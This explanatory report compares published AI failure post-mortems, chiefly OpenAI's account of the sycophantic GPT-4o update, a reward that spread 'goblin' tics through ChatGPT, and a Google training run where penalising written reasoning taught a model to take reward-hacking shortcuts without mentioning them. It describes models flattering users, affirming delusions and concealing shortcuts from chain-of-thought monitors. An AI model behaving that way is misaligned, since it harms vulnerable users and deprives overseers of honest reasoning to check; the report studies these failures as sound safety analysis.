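# Proximate and root causes in published AI failure post-mortems

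## What is an AI post-mortem, and when does an explanation reach a root cause?

An AI post-mortem is a published account of why an AI system failed and what will change afterwards. The system's developer usually writes it, though occasionally an outside investigator does. Post-mortems published between 2016 and late 2026 cover very different failures. Some concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Others concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The most recent ones often concern agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or change files. Some agents have destroyed data or broken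 into outside systems.

The accounts also differ in how far back they go. One may stop at a bad configuration file, while another also covers what the model's training rewarded, who decided to release the model, and under what pressure. Accident investigators have long faced the question of how far back an explanation should go, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field, though the post-mortem itself comes from software companies.

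### Blameless reviews

Site reliability engineering is Google's name for keeping large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, from Google's handbook on the subject, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken to resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. Teams decide in advance which events call for one, such as any data loss, downtime beyond a set threshold, or a fault that people had to find by hand because monitoring missed it. Senior engineers review the draft, and one suggested review question is whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep".

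These reviews are blameless, meaning the writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then looks for why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the habit to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, gave the practical argument in *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (Kitchen Soap, 2012). An engineer who expects punishment leaves out details, so managers know less about how the work is actually done, and someone else can run into the same fault. Allspaw also warned of hindsight bias, which is judging a past decision by an outcome its makers could not yet see. He wanted reviewers to ask why an action made sense at the time to the person who took it.

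A blameless post-mortem can still describe the decisions that led to a failure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, which draws on answers from more than 50 teams, treats accountability as compatible with blameless review, since people can be responsible for fixing a fault without being punished for it. Similarly, an AI developer can report that it launched a model despite its testers' doubts without naming the manager who approved the launch. But Google's engineers wrote mostly for colleagues, while AI post-mortems go to customers, journalists and regulators. A convention meant to make engineers candid with each other can let developers omit the decision-makers' role from a public report.

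Most engineers want a post-mortem to produce a list of fixes. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* cites survey data in which 91% of respondents called recording these fixes the core purpose of their reviews. This focus probably biases explanations towards causes that can be fixed quickly.

A later Google book also has a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which describes a real outage involving an automated job for retiring a rack of servers. The job wiped the rack's disks but failed at a later step, so staff ran it again. The list of machines to wipe came back empty because the first run had already wiped them, and the software took an empty list to mean "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every server of that type in the world. Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres took over the traffic. The chapter contrasts two write-ups. The bad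 one blamed a single engineer and proposed to "make humans less error-prone". The good one traced the flaws through several teams' systems. Three years later a similar incident took some of the same kind of servers out of service, and Google credits the earlier fixes with keeping it much smaller.

### How a learned behaviour differs from a bug

In the disk-wiping case, an engineer can find where the software misreads an empty list, correct it, and rerun the job to confirm the fix. Some failures of AI products can be traced and fixed in the same way. But when a chatbot starts to flatter people, there may be no line of code at fault, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to. The behaviour comes from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The developer can end the failure by restoring the previous version without learning what caused it.

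Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which the assistant answers as the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, each answer receives a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The score may come from human raters, users' thumbs-up clicks, a second model trained to imitate raters, or automatic checks such as whether a program runs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and the same training changes this chain of thought. The developer then runs evaluations, which test ability and safety with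 set questions or simulated tasks. It may also have staff try the model by hand, or give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Someone reviews the results and approves the launch. The finished product usually also has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can edit in minutes without retraining the model.

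A reward signal only approximates what the developer wants, so a model may learn to earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Misalignment is the broader term for a model pursuing something other than what its developers and users intend. Either is harder to confirm as a cause than a software bug. To learn for certain whether a particular reward produced a behaviour, a developer may have to retrain the model without that reward, which costs far more than rerunning a job on some servers.

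### Proximate causes, root causes and the counterfactual test

In 2003 the American space agency had several definitions of "root cause" in its own rules and courses, and its safety office tried to settle on one. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) gives these meanings:

- A proximate cause is an event or condition immediately before the failure that directly produced it, and without which the failure would not have happened.
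- A root cause is one of several factors that created the proximate cause, and without which the failure would likewise not have happened. The slides place root causes among organisational matters such as budgets, staffing, policy and management decisions.
- A contributing factor may have helped the failure along, but removing it would not by itself have prevented anything.

NASA's example is a blown fuse that puts out the lights. An electrician can replace the fuse, which was the proximate cause, or also repair the short circuit that blew it. If the wiring decayed because nobody had budgeted for maintenance, other circuits will fail too until someone funds it. Replacing the fuse, repairing the short circuit and funding maintenance are all corrective actions, which are changes made after a failure to prevent it from recurring, but they differ in how many future failures they prevent.

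For AI systems, it is better to leave open whether a root cause must be organisational, so this report uses the term for a deeper condition that produced the proximate cause and would produce similar failures if left in place. The software industry uses the term more loosely. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of outages between 2010 and 2017, counts triggers separately from root causes. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes triggered 31%. The most common root cause was "software", at 41%, compared with 20% for failures in the development process. Under NASA's definition, a software fault would be an intermediate cause, and the analyst would still have to ask how it got there.

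NASA's analysts use a counterfactual test to decide what counts as a cause. They draw a tree with the failure at the top and every suspected cause beneath it, then ask whether the failure would have happened without each one. If it would have, they remove that suspected cause from the tree.

Too many causes pass this test. The data on the erased disks would have survived if nobody had rerun the job, if the first run had finished, if the software had read the empty list correctly, or, strictly speaking, if Google had never bought the machines. The test separates causes from irrelevant events but doesn't help us choose among the causes. Occasionally it even rejects real ones. If two faults were each enough to cause the failure, removing either alone would have changed nothing, so both fail the test. Asking "why?" five times in a row, a popular method in software teams, doesn't solve the problem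 either. Andrew Hatch of LinkedIn, whom The Pragmatic Engineer quotes, warns that the method follows one line of causes and can miss the others.

So the investigator has to choose where to stop, using a criterion called the stopping rule. Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that finding the causes of an accident after the fact always depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", and that this has ethical and legal consequences as well as theoretical ones. Under NASA's explicit rule, analysts keep asking why until they reach the organisational factors, find a problem that neither the agency nor its contractors can correct, or run out of data. Many investigators follow a rule they never state. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a common one, in which the search ends at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently. Some safety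 researchers, including Dekker (2017) in *The Field Guide*, deny that accidents have root causes at all.

### Six causal levels

Post-mortems are easier to compare on a common scale. The table uses a working scale with six levels, which is not taken from any agency's standard. In the invented example, a furniture shop's support chatbot starts promising refunds on sofas that customers bought months ago, although the shop gives refunds only within 30 days. The shop trained the chatbot itself, starting from a model anyone can download.

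| Causal level | What it covers | The refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that set the failure off | On Monday the shop switched its chatbot to a new version, and the false promises began that afternoon. |
| Technical mechanism | How the system produced the bad output | Faced with a request for a late refund, the new version gave the answer most likely to please, although the 30-day rule stood in its system prompt. |
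| Missed check | The test or safeguard that could have caught the problem | The shop's evaluations scored politeness and speed, and none compared the chatbot's promises with the refund rules. |
| Training incentive | What the training rewarded | The reward signal came from ratings that customers gave as the chat ended, days before any of them learned that no refund was coming. |
| Organisational decision | Who chose what, and what they knew | The head of support approved the launch after reading a tester's note that the new version agreed to everything. |
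| Outside pressure | What pushed the organisation from outside | A rival had launched a chatbot in the spring, and the head of support brought the shop's own launch forward by a month in reply. |

All six sentences can be true together, and five pass the counterfactual test fairly clearly. The sixth, about the rival's launch, passes only if the shop would have used the extra month to fix the problem, which we can't tell from the table. The missed check is also a different sort of cause from the training incentive, because it allowed the bad behaviour through rather than creating it.

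Corrective actions further down the scale can prevent more kinds of failure. Restoring the old version would stop the refund promises by Tuesday. A new test for such promises would catch the same failure next time, but it would miss a chatbot that invents delivery dates. Basing the reward on how satisfied customers are a month later would weaken the incentive to tell any pleasing falsehood that customers discover within that month. Requiring the head of support to answer a tester's objection in writing would help with problems unrelated to reward signals. A deeper fix is not necessarily more important, however, and the shop should stop the refund promises before it redesigns its training.

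Where an investigation can fairly stop also depends on who is investigating. If the shop had rented a finished model from an AI company, it could not have changed the training, and under NASA's rule its investigation might reasonably end with its own tests and decision to launch. The AI company could have changed the training, so its investigation could not fairly stop there.

### Stopping too early, and going deep without evidence

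According to NASA training slides from 2007, investigators usually stop too soon, after identifying the part or person that failed, then the type of failure and its immediate cause.

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more recent example. It fired its thrusters at the wrong time on its first uncrewed flight in 2019, because of a coding error, and lost three thrusters on its second in 2022. Thrusters failed again in June 2024, with two astronauts aboard. In February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the earlier investigations "often stopped at the proximate (direct) cause" and in some cases had got even that cause wrong (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

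The investigation into Boeing's capsule did not establish the physical cause of the thruster failures, according to Aerospace America, but it still named organisational root causes. One was NASA's hands-off way of buying and managing the capsule, which left the agency without the knowledge to certify it. The organisational findings explain why NASA put people on a spacecraft it did not understand well enough, which is a separate question from why the thrusters failed. Isaacman said in NASA's announcement that Boeing built the capsule but NASA accepted it.

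An account can also name a deep cause without enough evidence. AI developers nearly always face competition, including when nothing goes wrong, so competition alone cannot explain why a particular model failed in a particular way. An investigator needs evidence that competitive pressure affected the case, such as a launch date that moved after a rival's announcement or a message that gives the deadline as the reason for skipping a test. The Starliner investigators identified both a pressure and its effect when they found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden concerns about technical faults.

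Evidence of that kind is often incomplete. Under NASA's 2003 slides, an analyst may call a cause "probable" when there is more evidence for it than against it, and it stays on the tree until someone disproves it. An AI developer could use the same label for a training incentive that it suspects but has not yet tested by retraining the model.

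## What did OpenAI say caused the 2025 sycophancy update, and what came out later?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two explanations in one week, and reporters and lawyers added substantially to them over the next eighteen months.

### Two explanations in one week

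The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI's staff edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

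Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on social media that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. On his account, part of the fault lay in the system message (also called a system prompt), outside the model's training. Neither of OpenAI's own posts lists the system prompt as a cause.

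The first of those posts, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short. In it, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, criticised the post as "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) wrote that it reminded him of a good post-mortem of a service outage. The table places both OpenAI posts on the six causal levels.

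| Causal level | First post | Post of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An update released the week before | The update of 24 to 25 April |
| Technical mechanism | The model leaned towards supportive but insincere replies | It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and its memory of past chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse |
| Missed check | Not discussed, beyond a promise of more evaluations | No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the trial with users measured the wrong things to reveal it |
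| Training incentive | Too much focus on short-term feedback | A new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal |
| Organisational decision | Not discussed | OpenAI launched although some testers felt the model was slightly off, because trial users liked it |
| Outside pressure | Not discussed | Not discussed |

The biggest difference is in the fifth row. A reader of only the first post could reasonably conclude that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything odd before the launch.

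### How an added reward can reverse a ranking

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

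Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model tries out a candid reply and a flattering one. The primary signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. User feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the combined scores are:

- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
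- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.8*w* is greater than 0.3, or when feedback carries more than 37.5% of the weight. Raising that weight from 30% to 45% lowers the candid reply's score from 0.68 to 0.62 and raises the flattering reply's from 0.62 to 0.68, so training starts to make flattery more likely. The primary signal has not changed, so an engineer who inspected it alone would find nothing wrong.

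The same arithmetic fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. Suppose two new signals both score the flattering reply higher, with the same scores as the feedback above, and each has 20% of the weight. With one signal added, the candid reply still leads by 0.72 to 0.58, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI tests its adjustments independently and then combines them into one model, so such a problem would appear only in the final evaluation. Each signal would also pass the counterfactual test, since removing either one would have kept the candid reply ahead.

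OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its account an "early assessment". It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the checks let it through

The final evaluation did not measure sycophancy, so it could not catch the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related behaviour, such as models that mirror their users, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included a rule on the subject, quoted in Fortune: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Testing for sycophancy was also feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test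 in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a trial with a small share of users. In these trials, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people use the product. The new reward signal measured roughly the same things. A model trained to win immediate approval will probably do well in a trial that measures immediate approval, so the test's good result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals for sycophancy, but it did not mention this overlap with the training.

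The remaining safeguard was a group of experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, some were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company launched the update because its numbers were good, despite what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. A week later, it wrote that this was "the wrong call".

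That is an unusually direct admission for a company about a launch, and hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. Testers presumably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine. But the post doesn't explain why OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of trial users than to the judgement of people hired to spot what such trials miss. It also doesn't say who made the decision or whether the update was meant to help the company meet growth targets.

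### What reporters learned from inside the company

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its November 2025 investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, so the evidence for the article's claims varies in strength.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired a firm in early 2023 to measure how often people used the chatbot. He said the hire was "controversial at the time" among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed that leaders had received a warning in March. People had been writing to the chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT understood them as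 no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

The reporters do not name their sources for the details of the launch. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tested the best handful with users. Four employees said the version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. In its post, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it tracks, but did not mention that users were more likely to return to this version.

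The anonymous accounts also appear to conflict with what OpenAI wrote about its testers. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the complaint was that HH was too validating and too eager to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. Both versions could be true if OpenAI did not count the Slack discussion as part of hands-on testing. But if the employees remember correctly, the decision-makers could have had a much more specific warning than the post suggests. The Slack messages that would settle the question are not public.

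The rollback was also less complete than OpenAI's announcement suggested. OpenAI told users they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, called GG inside the company, dated from late March. According to the Times, it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly said made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI stayed with GG to keep the gains in maths, science and coding that had come with it.

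If GG was already sycophantic, the thumbs signal added in April can explain why the flattery got worse, but not where it came from. A Wall Street Journal report suggested an earlier source. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that an internal shift towards relying on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to further passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, in a post with the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they chose. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Its success with users led engineers to keep relying on it in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. The Journal's sources for this were people involved in training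 the models.

OpenAI's posts are hard to reconcile on this point. The first described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second presented them as new in the April update. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not used them this way before. The clicks may have played some other role earlier, or the first post may have been loosely worded. Either way, a reader of the second post would not learn that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on what users preferred.

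Most of the evidence about growth targets concerns a later period. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told employees that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to the Journal, as cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). That target may already have existed in April, but no published account shows that anyone cited it when deciding to launch HH. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return, because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

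### What the lawsuits add

By October 2026, nine American states had sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs had filed more than a dozen cases. A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, so it isn't documentary evidence. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state explicitly alleges everything except OpenAI's own public statements "upon information and belief."

The dates in two of the private cases are more informative about causes. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes conversations in which GPT-4o affirmed a man's belief that he was a divine figure, before he attempted suicide in late March 2025. Some took place in the first half of March, before either of the updates that Altman called sycophantic. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a woman who died by suicide in July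 2025, two months after the rollback. Her family's lawyers allege that the chatbot first suggested a crisis line, then agreed with her reasons for not calling one.

If these transcripts are representative, the behaviour began before the withdrawn update and outlasted it. They may not be, because plaintiffs choose which passages to quote. In another case, over the death of teenager Adam Raine, OpenAI objected that the family had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context" and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

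The Carrier complaint's account of OpenAI's decisions draws heavily on press reports and on testimony from a separate trial between Elon Musk and Altman. Its most specific allegation about pressure is that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's original release in May 2024 to beat a Google announcement by a day, cut safety testing to one week and overruled staff who wanted longer. If true, this would link a rival's schedule to shortened testing, but that launch came eleven months before the sycophantic update.

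*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states that sued in October 2026 cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. The public record fits a less deliberate explanation at least as well. OpenAI's written rules discouraged flattery, its engineers rewarded the model for responses users liked, and the company then tolerated some flattery in a version it valued for other reasons. The difference may matter more to a court than to an engineer, because the same reward would encourage the same flattery whatever the motive.

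An investigation by 42 states may produce better evidence. In June 2026, the states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The records could show what information was available to the people who approved HH. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively".

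### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI traced the failure to a training incentive, but almost every fix it listed concerned checks and launch decisions. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. The only promise to change what training rewarded was in the short first post, where OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

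OpenAI did make some changes. It decided to speed up work on sycophancy tests that was already under way in April. Users can now choose between several personalities for ChatGPT, as the first post had promised. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to look for signs of distress, which it had not done that spring. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

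GPT-4o itself remained available until 13 February 2026. OpenAI's official reason for retiring it was declining traffic. But The Decoder, citing a Journal report, says officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

The commitment to block launches is the hardest to verify, because the public usually doesn't find out about an update that OpenAI holds back. The Times doesn't describe any such update.

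OpenAI moved back towards training on user feedback within eight months. Schechner and colleagues reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from its upside, a significant rise in daily use. This is the clearest sign of outside pressure on what OpenAI rewards in training, but the code red came after the sycophancy failure and so cannot have caused it.

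### How strong is the case against user feedback?

OpenAI's own diagnosis is the most direct evidence of the cause. The Times stated it more firmly than the company had, reporting that teams examined the components of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The Journal's account supports this diagnosis. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals were not much better at science or reasoning, so greater ability in those subjects probably does not explain why the model was so popular.

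ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release of GPT-5, which some users found cold. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth picked up again after two further updates gave the model a warmer personality. The change in personality may have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate, because users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected, and the later updates also improved its performance on work tasks. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, because a friendly model can still tell someone that a business plan is bad.

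Frequent use also may not mean that people are benefiting. Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. Either way, a company's usage figures can rise while its users are doing badly.

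None of this evidence isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports retraining the April model without it, so the signal is a probable cause by NASA's standard.

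## Is a faulty training reward a root cause?

Two accounts from 2026 provide better evidence that training caused a particular behaviour than OpenAI gave for the effect of thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and Google described what happened when it accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Neither case seems to have hurt anyone, but more harmful habits could arise in the same ways.

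### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff started looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked them to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The post doesn't give the earlier rate for "goblin", so we can't tell how often an ordinary user saw the word. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

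Mentions rose even more with GPT-5.4, released early the next year, and this time OpenAI looked at where they were coming from. Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, had a system prompt with instructions to be a "playful and wise" mentor. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). If few responses used the word more than once, a Nerdy response was also about 78 times as likely to contain it at all.

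That ratio alone doesn't show that training was the cause. A playful system prompt will make any model somewhat whimsical, and people who choose a Nerdy personality may well ask about fantasy games more than most. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

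Comparing answers to the same task largely rules out the fantasy-games explanation. It doesn't show whether the creatures themselves or the playful writing around them raised the reward, but the result would be much the same, because training also reinforces whatever else is in a high-scoring answer.

It was harder to explain why goblins also appeared for people who had never chosen Nerdy, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. When it tracked mentions over the course of training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. All of ChatGPT's personalities can run on the same model weights, so training under one prompt can change how the model writes under another. OpenAI thinks the habit then fed on itself:

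1. The Nerdy reward gave high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contained goblins.
3. Training made such answers more common, so the model produced more goblins in later rounds.
4. OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on these examples made the model still more likely to mention goblins.

A slight preference can build up this way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training makes such answers 5% more common. After 21 rounds, the rate is almost 2.8 in 1,000. If the developer fine-tunes its next model on those answers, that model may start at about 2.8, and another 21 rounds with the same reward would take it to nearly 8. Removing the reward before the second model's training would stop the increase, but the rate would stay near 2.8 unless someone also cleaned the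 data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. A search of that model's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt. This fits the idea that the habit had passed into the data, although OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether the Nerdy reward was also still active in GPT-5.5's training.

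As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users found the instruction soon after the release. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI published its explanation because so many people were talking about it.

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward. But it showed which answers the reward favoured and that the habit grew while the reward was in use. It also found the same words in the data for the next model.

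### How a penalty hid a model's shortcuts

Google's case concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. These shortcuts are often visible in the model's chain of thought, so developers read it to catch them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and no Google product uses the resulting model.

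Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An engineer who saw only the 61% drop would probably conclude that the penalty was working.

The table combines these figures for a run that begins with 1,000 shortcuts. It assumes that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, which Google did not claim.

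| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only 10%. The 61% fall was in telltale words, which the model may have used less often even when it still described what it was doing. It therefore can't be read as a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model admitted to.

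The penalty could have this effect because a model can avoid it in two ways. It can stop taking shortcuts, and may then lose the points they earned, or it can take them and leave out the incriminating sentence. Either way, it avoids a penalty based on the written reasoning. In a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the hacking terms stayed at roughly the same level throughout. This is good but not quite conclusive evidence that the penalty was the cause, since the two runs may have differed in other ways. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

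This kind of fault is harder to investigate than the goblins were. The Nerdy reward left a distinctive word that anyone could count, but the penalty removed some of the evidence that a later post-mortem would need. A developer that relied on the model's reasoning to find out why it had cheated would have found less evidence as the cheating increased.

### Why nobody caught the rewards sooner

OpenAI had a first chance to find the goblin reward in November 2025, when its staff measured the rise in creature words. They apparently did not trace the rise to a cause until after GPT-5.4 came out. The delay is understandable, since a goblin in an answer is harmless and some users liked them. The company notes that most faults lower a test score or make some training measurement jump, which points to a specific change, but this fault did neither.

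The delay mattered because GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had found the root cause. OpenAI calls this unfortunate, but doesn't give the start date or say whether anyone considered cleaning the data partway through. Restarting an expensive training run to get rid of goblins would be hard to justify. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI would have followed a different procedure for a habit that was equally gradual but harmful. OpenAI also doesn't say who approved the Nerdy reward, or whether anyone checked what else it favoured before training began.

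Looking for this kind of fault in advance is harder than it was for OpenAI, which knew which words to look for by the time it ran its comparison. If auditors compared 10,000 common words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and 1% seemed to be favoured by chance, they would have 100 false leads to examine for a single reward. They would also find real differences that are acceptable, because a reward for playful writing is supposed to favour some words over others. The check could still be worth running before a reward affects several generations of models, particularly now that agents such as Codex can do much of the comparing.

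The passage that Cheng quotes covers the measured effects of Google's penalty but not how it came to apply to the reasoning. Two other developers have made similar mistakes, and more is known about how long those went unnoticed. OpenAI had a policy against scoring a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, because the model might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. A new automated system then found that the company had accidentally scored reasoning in parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and a series of Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

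Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepted that conclusion. Redwood, an AI safety research group, noted that OpenAI had retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score for informative reasoning unchanged, but had not retrained GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the error had taught models to avoid mentioning worrying goals. If a model mentioned such goals in one answer in a thousand, and the scoring marked down only those answers, the model could learn to stop mentioning them without any change in the overall score.

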